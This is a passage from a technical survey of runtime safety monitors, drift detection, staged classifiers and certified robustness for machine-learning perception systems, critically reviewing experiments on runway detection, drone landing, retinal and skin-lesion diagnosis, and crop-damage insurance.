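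Other detectors measure the distance from an image's features to those of the training images, as ShiftGuard and CANARY do. A detector can also use an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress training images and reconstruct them. Autoencoders tend to reconstruct unfamiliar images badly, so a large reconstruction error can trigger a rejection. SMIRK, a demonstration braking system described in a later section, uses an autoencoder as its input supervisor.

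### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues tested the three monitors on LARD, a public dataset of runway images. They trained YOLOv5-n, a small, fast object detector, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and used 1,458 images of five other runways for validation. All of these images were inside the ODD. The 2,212 synthetic test images showed 79 further runways and included some views outside the ODD.

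An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway or drew a false box. A box was correct only if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the total area the two boxes covered.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Right answers lost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 3.5 |
| Image | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 3.7 |
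| Box | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 1.7 |
| ODD and image | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 3.7 |
| ODD and box | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 2.7 |
| Image and box | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 2.8 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 3.2 |

The detector is right about four times as often as it is wrong, so rejecting its answers at random would lose about 4.0 right answers for each error caught. The ODD and image monitors were only slightly better than random rejection, while the box monitor was more than twice as efficient.

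The case for using all three monitors looks weak on these images. With the box monitor alone, the system answers 89% of images and 18.1% of its answers are wrong, compared with the 59% and 17.7% reported earlier for all three.

Dario and colleagues see the nearly additive safety gains as evidence that the monitors complement one another. The measured combined gain was 0.097, close to the 0.102 expected if the three monitors caught errors independently. The monitors catch mostly different errors, but three monitors that rejected images at random would show the same pattern. The table is therefore poor evidence that each monitor finds its own kind of error.

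### Fog, blur and noise

The image monitor is meant for degraded images, but the ordinary test set contained few, so in a second experiment Dario and colleagues applied five kinds of corruption to the test images, each at three severities. The ODD monitor was not involved because the corruptions did not change the recorded position and attitude. The table compares the share of all images that each monitor rejected with the share of the detector's errors that it caught. If the two shares are equal, the monitor did no better than random rejection.

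| Corruption | Detector's error rate | Image monitor: rejected / errors caught | Box monitor: rejected / errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, small | 24% | 40% / 37% | 13% / 21% |
| Fog, large | 29% | 95% / 96% | 17% / 27% |
| Brightness, small | 28% | 81% / 85% | 15% / 23% |
| Defocus blur, medium | 42% | 100% / 100% | 21% / 22% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 39% | 19% / 16% | 17% / 16% |
| Gaussian noise, small | 32% | 100% / 100% | 15% / 12% |
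| Gaussian noise, large | 82% | 100% / 100% | 13% / 6% |

In five of the 15 settings, the image monitor caught every error only because it rejected every image. With small Gaussian noise it rejected 99.8% of images, although the detector was still right on 68% of them. In heavy fog, images that the detector got right but the monitor rejected made up two-thirds of the total. Medium frosted blur nearly doubled the detector's error rate, but the monitor rejected only 19% of images.

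The image monitor therefore mainly detects bad conditions. Among images with the same corruption, it barely distinguishes those the network will get wrong from those it will get right. That may be enough if the corruption is severe. With large Gaussian noise, the network is wrong on 82% of images, so a pilot loses little when the system stops giving outputs.

The box monitor did worst on noise, where it caught fewer errors than random rejection would have. A likely reason is that it examines the features of each detected runway. If noise hides the runway completely, the detector reports nothing and the monitor has no features to check.

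Dario and colleagues consider availability too low for safety-critical use even with a single monitor. They say their framework will be fully validated only when each type of monitor performs well. They left out LARD's real footage because the detector had been trained only on synthetic images. The results therefore do not directly measure how often the image monitor would reject frames from a real camera.

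### Flight tests of an ODD monitor

Torens and colleagues obtained much better results from operating limits. They used a six-rotor drone to represent an air taxi that must not land if anyone is on the landing pad. They used a YOLOv7-tiny detector to detect people, represented by mannequins, in images from a downward-facing camera. The ODD required an altitude of 20 to 50 metres, a speed of at most 10 metres per second and a camera within 10 degrees of vertical. It also confined the drone to set areas of the airfield.

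The drone took 6,993 pictures on twelve flights. Torens and colleagues labelled a random sample of 587, which showed 684 mannequins. Across the whole sample, 74% of the boxes the detector drew were correct, and it found 51% of the mannequins. In the pictures taken within the limits on altitude, speed and camera angle, these figures rose to 96% and 87%.

Part of the improvement comes from the test design. Six of the twelve flights were planned to break at least one limit, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. An operator who normally stays within the limits would see less benefit. The detector also missed 13% of the mannequins inside the ODD, and the ODD monitor could not catch those errors.

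The altitude limit separates easy pictures from hard ones because a person at 80 metres covers few pixels. But the limits in the runway experiment describe a normal approach, and the detector was wrong on 22% of images outside them and 20% of images inside. An ODD monitor therefore improves accuracy only if engineers set its limits near the conditions where the network starts to fail.

On the last flight, three layers of transparent tape over the lens imitated a sensor fault. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but every blurred picture had an edge value of at most 0.01, while every picture from the flights within the ODD had one of at least 0.1, so the edge value alone was enough to detect this fault. The monitors were not yet connected to the autopilot, so the flights did not test whether rejecting pictures would have made a landing safer.

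### Novelty as a stand-in for error

Many researchers judge a monitor by whether it separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, some of whom proposed the safety gain measure, argue against this practice in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022). They think a monitor should reject wrong answers, and they give three reasons why an image's unfamiliarity is a poor guide to whether the classifier is wrong.

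- Nobody can say exactly where unfamiliarity begins. When they brightened CIFAR-10 photographs in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38%, with no obvious point at which the photographs became out-of-distribution.
- Networks often classify unfamiliar images correctly, and a monitor that rejects these images lowers availability for nothing.
- Networks also make errors on familiar images, and a monitor that looks only for novelty accepts them.

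Guérin and colleagues measured the effect by simulating a perfect novelty detector, which rejected every unfamiliar image and accepted every familiar one. They tested it on 54 combinations of 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two network designs. The sets contained new classes, altered photographs, or images that an attacker had modified to fool the network. Even with new classes, where every answer is wrong by definition, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of all errors in most cases. It missed more with altered and attacked images.

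The 7% figure probably understates the problem, because it depends on how common unfamiliar images are in the test. If a network misclassifies 500 of 10,000 familiar images and the test adds 10,000 images of new classes, the perfect detector catches 10,000 of 10,500 errors, or 95%. If only 100 images of new classes appear among the same number of familiar images in use, it catches 100 of 600 errors, or 17%.

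In practice, novelty detectors can miss unfamiliar images. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance in its feature space separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Training had not required the network to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped.

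Li and colleagues also found that keeping only the feature directions most useful for detecting a given set of unfamiliar images raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set worked badly on others, so a designer who does not know what kind of unfamiliar image will appear cannot choose them in advance.

The choice of target also affects which monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, and the ranking for detecting errors differed from the ranking for detecting unfamiliar images. They also found that building the boxes in box monitors only from correctly classified training images raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, without noticeably more false alarms.

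### The precautionary reply

Dario and colleagues defend rejecting unfamiliar images even when the network would have classified them correctly. They argue that such images should be rare in practice, so a high rejection rate among them is acceptable. Hodge and colleagues support the same policy at the edge of the ODD, because a safety case does not cover conditions outside the ODD.

The limits of the guarantees and error-free tests described earlier are another reason for caution. If nobody has tested the system in fog, a correct answer on a foggy image may be luck. An input monitor can help keep the system within the conditions for which there is evidence, without having to predict individual errors.

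This is a good argument for having an input monitor, but the precautionary policy is practical only if the monitor rarely rejects ordinary images. The image monitor in the runway experiment rejected 19% of the uncorrupted test images, and the classifier was right about four-fifths of those. A safety case should therefore report the rejection rate in normal conditions separately from the rate in abnormal ones. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) also recommends testing the whole system with and without the monitor, so that evaluators can see which rejections prevented dangerous behaviour.

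### Monitors built from examples of failure

One response to the novelty argument is to measure where the classifier fails and set the monitor's limits there. Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, did this for a network that inspects welds at a Renault factory. They altered the brightness and blur of test images in steps and placed the limits where the network's performance dropped sharply.

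The French testing laboratory LNE then checked the monitor on 11,000 images. The monitor raised an alarm on 90% to 100% of the images with medium or strong degradation, depending on the type of degradation. Between 21% and 32% of its alarms were for images with slight degradation or none. LNE judged the alarms by how degraded the images were, so these figures do not show how many of the network's errors the monitor caught.

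In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) at the University of York trained a second network to learn the limits of a traffic-sign classifier. The classifier was 98% accurate on 4,110 images of speed limit signs. They combined five levels of haze with five levels of blur, including zero for each, to make 25 versions of the test set, or 102,750 images. They measured the classifier's accuracy on each version and assigned that version to one of three operating modes.

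| Accuracy on the version | What the car should do | Number of versions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 70% | Drive normally | 15 |
| 40% to 70% | Limit its speed | 7 |
| Below 40% | Stop or hand over to a person | 3 |

Finally, they trained a network to predict the operating mode from a single image. It predicted the right mode for 92% of the test images, whereas always predicting "drive normally" would have been right for 60%.

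The 92% figure probably overstates how well the monitor would do on a road. Vardal and colleagues shuffled the degraded images before dividing them into training and test sets, so versions of the same photograph could appear in both. They also applied haze and blur evenly over each image, but real rain and fog are uneven. In addition, the monitor predicts how dangerous the conditions are, not whether the classifier's current answer is wrong. In a version of the images where the classifier reads 72% of the signs correctly, the monitor's correct label for every image is "drive normally", including the images the classifier misreads.

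Vardal and colleagues warn that different accuracy thresholds could produce more missed dangers or more false warnings, and that people may ignore or switch off a monitor that warns too often. They suggest waiting for several high-risk images before warning. This would suit a camera that records the same sign in many frames.

A monitor can also learn from failures on individual images. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, labelled each training photograph by whether a YOLOv8 detector missed anyone in it. Their monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and learns to make the two agree when the detector has found everyone. They set its threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate.

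Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people in ordinary photographs. It found 84.5% of those in the images that the learned monitor accepted, but only about 65% with three monitors based on novelty. On six sets of unfamiliar images, such as sketches, tattoos and bad weather, the average was 34.2% with the learned monitor and 32.8% with a nearest-neighbour distance. Learning from failures thus helped greatly on familiar kinds of image but very little on unfamiliar ones. Engineers have no examples of failures in conditions they did not foresee, so a learned monitor still needs an input monitor alongside it.

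In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues tried to make the internal check understandable to a certification reviewer. Their network locates the four corners of a runway. They broke its internal features into 512 recurring patterns and called a pattern "contentful" if it appeared at similar rates in images from a flight simulator and three satellite-image services. Many contentful patterns matched threshold markings, runway edges or the horizon. The non-contentful patterns tended to reflect the look of one image source.

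The monitor accepts an image if enough useful patterns are present. Using only 34 of the 512 patterns, it separated ordinary crops from crops without runway corners with an AUROC of 0.96. This is much easier than detecting errors, because the monitor only has to detect that the runway is missing. The result does not show that the monitor would flag a corner placed ten pixels from its true position.

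Relying on contentful patterns did not guarantee accuracy either. Two versions of the network gave these patterns similar weight (82% and 80%), but their median errors were 1.9 and 3.2 pixels.

### Slow drift

A monitor that checks images one at a time can miss a gradual change, because each image may still be within the monitor's limits. Kaakai and Raffi think persistent failures deserve particular attention. In a well-designed system, one wrong answer should not cause an accident by itself, but a classifier that keeps failing is more likely to coincide with a fault elsewhere. They propose monitoring over recent time windows and leave slow drift to a separate offline analysis.

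Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish several kinds of drift. In data drift, the images change, for instance because a camera is now used at night. In concept drift, the relationship between images and correct answers changes, as it would if a road authority gave an existing sign a new meaning. In label drift, the mix of classes changes. The true classes are often unknown during operation, so engineers track the images and the network's predictions as substitutes for accuracy.

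The simplest method is a statistical test on a batch of unlabelled images. Engineers choose a property, such as brightness or the confidence score, and compare its distribution in the new batch with its distribution in a large reference set. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which give the share of images at or below each value. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a gap of about 4.3 percentage points triggers an alarm with 1,000 new images, while a gap of about 0.43 points is enough with 100,000. Unless engineers also set a minimum size of change worth acting on, a busy system will therefore report changes too small to matter in practice.

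### Delay and false alarms

A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, tracks one number over time and raises an alarm when the number moves too far from its normal level. A tighter limit detects changes sooner but causes more false alarms.

Suppose a roadside camera's average edge value varies from day to day with a standard deviation of one unit. Dirt on the lens then lowers the average by one unit. The table applies if the daily values are independent and normally distributed.

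| Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms | Average delay in detecting the dirt |
|---|---|---|
| One day is 2 units low | 44 days | 6 days |
| One day is 3 units low | 2 years | 44 days |
| A nine-day average is 0.67 units low | 13 months | 11 days |
| A nine-day average is 1 unit low | 18 years | 18 days |
| Cumulative sum exceeds 5 units | 2.5 years | 10 days |

The last rule adds up small deviations. Each day, the system calculates how many units the value is below normal, subtracts 0.5 and adds the result to a running total. If the total becomes negative, the system resets it to zero. Under normal conditions the total stays near zero. Once the lens is dirty, the total rises by about half a unit a day and reaches 5 in about ten days. For detecting a small, lasting change, this rule is much better than waiting for one extreme day.

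The number of extra errors during a delay depends on how much the drift reduces accuracy. If the camera classifies 500 images a day and the dirt raises the error rate from 1% to 2%, a ten-day delay adds about 50 errors and a 44-day delay about 220. False alarms would be more frequent in practice than in the table, because a week of bad weather affects several days in a row.

### Harmless and harmful drift

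An alarm shows that the images have changed, but the change may not reduce the classifier's accuracy. For example, dusk and rain might darken the images equally, while a classifier that is 98% accurate in clear daylight stays at 98% at dusk and drops to 80% in rain.

| Mix of images | Daylight | Dusk | Rain | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 10% | 10% | 96.2% |
| More dusk | 50% | 40% | 10% | 96.2% |
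| More rain | 50% | 10% | 40% | 90.8% |

Average brightness falls by the same amount in the dusk and rain mixes, so a brightness test cannot distinguish them, even though only the rain has raised the error rate. A test on several properties, or on the network's internal features, might distinguish them, but it still would not show which one causes more classification errors.

Engineers can try to estimate accuracy without labels. One method uses the average confidence score, so a batch with an average of 0.93 has an estimated accuracy of 93%. This works only if the scores are still calibrated on the new images. Another method uses older, labelled images to set a threshold. If the network classified 95% of them correctly, engineers find the score that 95% of them exceeded, such as 0.70, and take the share of new images above that score as the estimated accuracy. This estimate will be too high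 if the drift produces confident errors, such as misclassified land birds photographed over water.

If a road authority changes the meaning of a sign, the correct answers change but the images and the network's outputs stay the same. A monitor that receives only images and outputs therefore cannot detect the change, and no method can avoid this problem without further assumptions.

In practice, a drift alarm is best treated as a reason to collect labels. In a random sample of 200 labelled images, the classifier would make about 8 errors if the drift came from more dusk images and about 18 if it came from more rain, which is usually enough to tell the two apart. A person can label a road sign in seconds. In mammography, labels can come so late that a hospital has to decide whether to keep using the software before it knows if the drift is harmful. A later section covers drift monitoring in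 mammography.

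## Experiments on classifiers arranged in stages

Where a monitor can only reject a doubtful image, a staged classifier can pass it to another classifier. Designers arrange classifiers in stages for four main reasons:

- to save computation, by using a large model only where a small one is not enough;
- to narrow the input, so that a specialist sees only the kind of image it learned from;
- to check a fast answer by slower reasoning;
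- to ask a person for part of the answer.

A staged system contains more trained parts than a single classifier, so it should perform better in some respect. Few studies have tested whether it makes fewer errors than one stronger model that abstains equally often, which is the fair comparison.

### Saving computation

*Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2004) describes the best-known early cascade. A photograph contains a very large number of small windows, and almost none holds a face. The first stage compares the brightness of a few rectangles, which takes about 60 processor instructions. Viola and Jones could set it to keep every face in a validation set while discarding half of the other windows. The remaining windows go to a slightly larger classifier, and so on through 38 stages, with no further checks on a window once any stage rejects it.

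Another experiment compared a cascade of ten small classifiers, each using 20 image features, with a single classifier using 200. The single classifier was trained on all the examples used to train the ten stages, so it was not at a disadvantage in training data. Accuracy was about the same, but the cascade was almost ten times as fast.

In *IDK Cascades* (2017), where IDK stands for "I don't know", a fast model passes images it classifies with low confidence to a slow model. If the fast model takes 1 unit of time per image, the slow model takes 10, and 20% of images reach the slow model, the average is 3 units per image. The aim is to match the slow model's accuracy, so a designer who can run the slow model on every image has little reason to use this kind of cascade. The fast model's confident errors also remain, because those images never reach the slow model.

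### Recall in a chain of filters

Recall is the share of cases of interest, such as occupied runways or tumours, that a system finds. If a filter wrongly dismisses one of these cases, no later stage can recover it. If their misses are independent, three filters in sequence with 99% recall each keep about 97% of these cases (0.99³), and ten keep about 90%.

Overlapping misses help a chain of filters, although they harm redundant channels. If three filters each keep 99% of dangerous cases and all miss the same ones, the chain still keeps 99%. Its recall can never exceed that of its weakest filter, however good the last stage is. If the misses are independent, each of the three filters needs a recall of about 99.7% for the chain to keep 99%. By the rule of three, supporting that figure for one filter takes about 900 dangerous cases without a miss.

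Multiplying the stages' recalls gives the exact recall of the whole system, without assuming independence, if engineers measure each stage's recall on the cases that reach it. Uddin, Ferdous and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Multi-Stage Pipelines*, measured recall this way for photographs of the retina, which can show several diseases at once. Their first stage separates healthy eyes from diseased ones, the second assigns diseased eyes to broad groups of disease, and the third names the individual diseases.

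| Stage | Disease instances that arrive | Lost at this stage | Recall of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy or diseased | 1,719 | 319 | 81% |
| Disease group | 1,400 | 269 | 81% |
| Individual disease | 1,131 | 116 | 90% |

The cascade found 1,015 instances, or 59%. The two coarse gates lost 34% of all instances and the specialists less than 7%. Lowering the first gate's threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 helped only a little. On validation images, the gate then passed 89.6% of diseased eyes, up from 84.5%, but dismissed 80% of healthy eyes, down from 91%.

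Uddin and colleagues also trained a single network of the same underlying design on the same images, and it found 62% of the instances. The 34% lost at the gates overstates the harm done by staging, because the single network missed 38% overall, including some of the same hard images. The cascade got every label right on slightly more images (68.7% against 67.9%). A second single network, whose output layer let evidence for one disease influence the scores for others, found 68% of the instances, a larger gain than came from dividing the task among eight models.

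### A crop-damage cascade with a limit on missed damage

Hagbe, Gounou and Zimé (2026), in *Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs*, designed a cascade around the consequences of a missed case. Maize farmers in Kenya photograph their fields with their phones, and an insurer uses the pictures to assess damage. The stakes are lower than in aviation or medicine, since a missed case can cost a farmer a badly needed payout but does not cause physical injury.

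The first network, called the sentinel, estimates the probability that the crop is damaged. If the probability is below a threshold, the system labels the crop healthy and stops. Otherwise it sends the photograph to a second network, called the expert, which labels the damage as drought or weeds. The expert cannot output "healthy", so it misdiagnoses every healthy crop that reaches it.

The safety constraint works through the choice of sentinel:

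1. After each pass through the training data, Hagbe and colleagues tried a range of thresholds on validation images.
2. They looked for thresholds at which the sentinel found at least 95% of damaged crops and cleared at least 40% of healthy ones.
3. Among the versions of the network that had such a threshold, they kept the one whose damage labels were most often right.

This makes the sentinel meet the limit on the validation images but, unlike the guarantees described earlier, does not bound its recall on new images. On the 3,571 test images, with a threshold of 0.5, the sentinel found 2,558 of the 2,616 damaged crops (97.8%) but also sent on 526 of the 955 healthy ones. Raising the threshold to 0.6 reduced the number of healthy crops sent on from 526 to 293, but missed damaged crops rose from 58 to 178, so recall fell below the 95% limit.

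Hagbe and colleagues report that their cascade missed up to 54% fewer cases than a single network that chose among healthy, drought and weeds. But the single network had no safety threshold, so much of the difference could arise because the cascade was more likely to report damage. To test this, they lowered the single network's threshold for damage to 0.30, a value chosen on validation images to meet the same 95% limit.

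The table compares the two systems when both stages of the cascade receive the same kind of image as the single network. "Sent on" is the share of images that each system treats as damaged. The drought score (F1) runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of drought cases found with the share of drought labels that are right. It covers only crops that are truly damaged.

| Images | System | Damage found | Healthy crops cleared | Sent on | Drought score |
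|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Single network | 96.5% | 62.2% | 80.8% | 0.877 |
| Clean | Cascade | 97.8% | 44.9% | 86.4% | 0.893 |
| Blur and colour changes | Single network | 98.7% | 28.9% | 91.3% | 0.734 |
| Blur and colour changes | Cascade | 99.1% | 27.6% | 91.9% | 0.865 |
| Sensor noise | Single network | 99.5% | 15.0% | 95.6% | 0.802 |
| Sensor noise | Cascade | 97.5% | 22.0% | 92.3% | 0.569 |

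Hagbe and colleagues reject the moved threshold because it sent 81% to 96% of the images to the expert stage, which removed most of the saving in work. Their own cascade sent 86% to 97% to that stage across its tests, so the objection applies to it at least as strongly. Even a perfect sentinel would have to send 73%, because that share of the crops is damaged.

On clean images, the single network looks slightly better than the cascade when both send on the same share of images. Interpolating between the cascade's results at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6 suggests that the cascade would find about 95% of damaged crops if it sent on 81% of images. The single network found 96.5% at that rate.

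The cascade's apparent advantage under corruption depends on which copy of the photograph the expert receives. In the main stress test, Hagbe and colleagues gave the sentinel and the single network corrupted copies but gave the expert a clean one. The expert's drought score did not change because its input had not changed. They justify this setup by assuming that the sentinel runs close to the phone and the expert runs on a server that prepares its images carefully, but a server cannot restore detail that the phone's camera never recorded.

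Their ablations, in which they changed one part of the system at a time, support the same explanation. On the same damaged crops, the expert's average score for drought and weeds was only 0.008 above the single network's (0.932 against 0.924), so specialisation contributed very little. Most of the robustness came from the clean copy, since the expert's drought score fell from 0.893 to 0.570 when they added sensor noise directly to its images.

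With blur and colour changes at both stages, the cascade still diagnosed drought better than the single network. Staging may not explain this, because Hagbe and colleagues had trained the expert partly on blurred and recoloured photographs. Corruption also made the sentinel err on the side of caution by sending more images to the expert, but the single network with its moved threshold erred in the same direction.

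### Successive narrowing of monument photographs

In the crop cascade, the second network makes a more detailed classification. Filters can also remove unsuitable images before they reach a specialist classifier. Antequera-Sánchez, Suárez-Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *SeNeDiF-OOD*, tested this on MonuMAI, a phone app that recognises four architectural styles: Hispanic-Muslim, Gothic, Renaissance and Baroque. Users also send pictures of other buildings, sculptures and unrelated objects, and the original app often detects arches and doorways in them.

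The system has four gates, each making a narrower distinction than the one before. Each gate uses a different detector, so the designers could choose a novelty detector for the first and last gates and ordinary two-class classifiers for the middle ones.

| Gate | Rejects | Share of suitable images kept |
|---|---|---|
| Is it an ordinary colour photograph? | Handwritten digits, textures | 97.8% |
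| Does it show a building? | People, objects, landscapes | 98.0% |
| Is the building a monument? | Ordinary buildings | 94.2% |
| Is the style one of the four? | Monuments in other styles | 81.2% |

Multiplying the four shares gives 73%. The measured recall of the whole chain was slightly higher, at 76%, probably because some photographs fail more than one gate. The designers set the last gate's threshold so that 95% of a sample of known-style images would pass, but the gate rejected 19% of the known-style monuments in the test, far more than the expected 5%. Many of these photographs came from users of the app, so a change in the kind of photograph might explain the difference.

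The test set had 6,354 images, of which 1,038 showed monuments in the four styles. The original app rejected an image only if it found no architectural elements in it. The published rates imply that this rule wrongly accepted about 1,330 images, compared with just over 100 for the gates. But the gates also wrongly rejected about 247 suitable monuments, up from about 105 under the original rule.

This is a large improvement in what the app accepts, but much of it comes from a stricter operating point. Across all thresholds, the AUROC rose only from 0.927 to 0.964. Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues did not compare the four gates with one strong detector trained on all the kinds of unsuitable image, so their experiment cannot show that successive narrowing caused the improvement. The gates do have a practical use, because a maintainer can see which one rejected an image and tell whether the app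 needs more styles or its users need better instructions.

### Checking a fast answer by slower reasoning

In *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture*, Salay and Czarnecki (2022) propose a design based on the psychological theory that people think in two ways, one fast and intuitive, the other slow and deliberate. They argue that a network trained only on images can never recognise cyclists perfectly, because a cyclist is anyone riding a vehicle that they propel themselves, and riders and their cycles can look like almost anything.

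1. A normaliser removes the effects of lighting, viewing angle and similar conditions.
2. A fast network classifies the result and gives a confidence score.
3. If the score is high enough, or there is no time for more, the system uses the fast answer.
4. Otherwise, a reasoning program considers other possible classes and puts yes-or-no questions to the image, such as whether the object has wheels or whether flowers cover the frame.
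5. Fast networks answer those questions. If an answer is too uncertain, the reasoning program can investigate it in the same way.

When time is short, the fast network can return several classes. For a person walking beside a bicycle, it might give 0.55 to cyclist, 0.40 to pedestrian and 0.05 to car. If the scores are calibrated, an action that is safe for both cyclists and pedestrians will be safe at least 95% of the time. Such an action may not exist, and if it does, it may be more cautious than necessary.

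Nobody has tested the complete architecture. Salay and Czarnecki review existing work on its parts, including networks that can stop early with a rough answer and a bird classifier that compares an image with typical fragments of each species. They leave to future work whether slow reasoning can correct the fast network on unfamiliar images. Their design starts the slow process based on the confidence score, so a confidently wrong answer would go unchecked.

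A simpler form of checking has passed a much more direct test, although on heart signals instead of images. *Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR Using the Existing ECG Channel* (Lim, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to let a defibrillator decide whether to give a shock without pausing chest compressions, which distort the signal. A first network proposes "shock" or "no shock". A second network, deliberately trained to lean towards the same answer, checks the proposal. If the second network still disagrees, the evidence is weak and the system abstains.

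On recordings from 464 people, the system abstained on only 1.1% to 1.5% of segments when the distortion was as strong as the heart signal. At that level, it met the American Heart Association's accuracy criteria that the data could test, but it failed them when the distortion was stronger. Single networks of the same size and computing cost did not match it. Lim and colleagues counted abstentions in these results, so the system could not improve its score by declining hard cases. This is evidence that a second stage can beat one model of equal size, although models of equal size can still abstain at different rates. Whether the same training method would work for images is an open question.

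### Asking a person to confirm features

When a classifier abstains, a doctor usually has to take over the whole case. *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (Joren, Marx and Ustun, 2024) describes a system that requires less of the doctor. It first estimates the probability that a skin lesion has each of 17 named features, such as dots or irregular blood vessels. A second, simpler model then estimates the probability of melanoma from those features. A person can confirm whether an uncertain feature is present, and the system recalculates its answer.

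Suppose that a lesion has a 60% chance of having irregular vessels, and that the probability of melanoma is 95% with them and 5% without. The system averages over both possibilities:

0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.59

If the system needs 90% confidence to answer, it abstains. Once a person has checked the vessels, the probability becomes either 95% or 5%, and the system can answer in both cases. When several features are uncertain, the system averages over every combination of their possible values.

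To use a person's time well, the system selects the feature whose confirmation should change the answer most. It measures this as q(1 − q)(a − b)², where q is the probability that the feature is present, and a and b are the probabilities of melanoma with and without it. In the example, the value is 0.24 × 0.81, or about 0.19. If the feature were equally uncertain but its presence changed the probability of melanoma by only 10 percentage points, the value would be 0.0024.

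The table gives coverage with a 20% confirmation budget. The one-stage network predicts the diagnosis directly from the image, without help. The skin cancer task includes melanoma and basal cell carcinoma.

| Confidence needed to answer | Melanoma: one-stage network | Melanoma: safeguard without help | Melanoma: safeguard with help | Skin cancer: one-stage network | Skin cancer: safeguard without help | Skin cancer: safeguard with help |
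|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0% | 4.3% | 52.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 0% | 14.3% | 72.9% | 0% | 36.6% | 39.0% |
| 85% | 0% | 14.3% | 100% | 32.9% | 36.6% | 85.4% |
| 80% | 0% | 34.3% | 100% | 86.6% | 36.6% | 85.4% |

Confirmation helped greatly with melanoma. For skin cancer, it made no difference at the strictest threshold, and at the loosest threshold the one-stage network answered slightly more images without help. Joren and colleagues acknowledge that named features may omit information that a network could take directly from the image.

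Joren and colleagues simulated each confirmation by replacing the estimated probability with the dataset's label for that feature, so no doctor took part and the simulated person never made a mistake. Real dermatologists may disagree about the features of a difficult lesion, as they did about the diagnoses in the skin-lesion study described earlier. The melanoma test set was also small, with only about 70 images judging by the published percentages. At the strictest threshold the system answered about 37 of them, too few to rule out an error rate of 8% even if every answer were correct.

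A hospital would also need to know how else it could use the doctor's time. Confirming one feature may take less time and training than making a diagnosis. But a doctor who has opened the image to look for irregular vessels may need only a few more seconds to judge the whole lesion. A fair trial would allow the same number of minutes for confirming features as for making full diagnoses and compare the errors, as trials of mammogram triage can do when software decides whether one or two radiologists read an examination.

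## Formal verification of the network and of the system around it

Formal verification tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a defined range, whereas the experiments described so far tested classifiers on samples of images. For a single network, the property is usually that small changes to an image do not change its classification. For a whole system, the property can concern safety more directly, such as whether an aircraft stays on the taxiway, but the proof then depends on measured error rates.

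### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image deliberately altered, usually very slightly, so that a network misclassifies it. A network's score depends on many thousands of pixel values, so many tiny changes that shift the score in the same direction can together change the classification. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that an attacker can usually find a change too small for a person to see. Attacks can also work on physical objects. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, cite a case where stickers on a stop sign made a network classify it as a speed limit sign.

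Many proposed defences resisted every known attack until somebody invented a stronger one. A robustness certificate is meant to end this cycle by proving that no change to a particular image within a given distance alters the classifier's answer. The two common measures of distance are the largest change to any single pixel value and the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1.

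A classifier can have a certificate for a wrong answer, such as labeling an occupied runway "clear". Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which it also has a certificate at the chosen distance.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues obtain certificates by adding random noise to the image and taking a vote.

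1. Choose a noise level σ and train the network on images with that much noise added.
2. Classify 100 noisy copies of the new image and note the most common class, A.
3. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many fall in class A.
4. From that count, compute a lower bound p on the probability that the network assigns a noisy copy to A. The bound has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
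5. If p is above one half, answer A and certify the radius below. Otherwise abstain.

The radius uses Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, because 99% of a normal distribution lies below 2.33 standard deviations above its mean. If q is an upper bound on the probability of the second most likely class, the radius is

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

Setting q to 1 − p gives the two-class form, R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and a lower bound of 0.99 on p, the certified radius is about 1.16. At the same 0.1% risk, 688 noisy copies are enough to establish that bound if the network puts all of them in class A.

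The proof uses the worst case among all networks that could have produced the same votes, which is a network with a flat boundary between A and everything else. Moving the image a distance d straight towards that boundary lowers the probability of A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than R. The proof doesn't depend on how the network works inside, so it applies to networks of any size.

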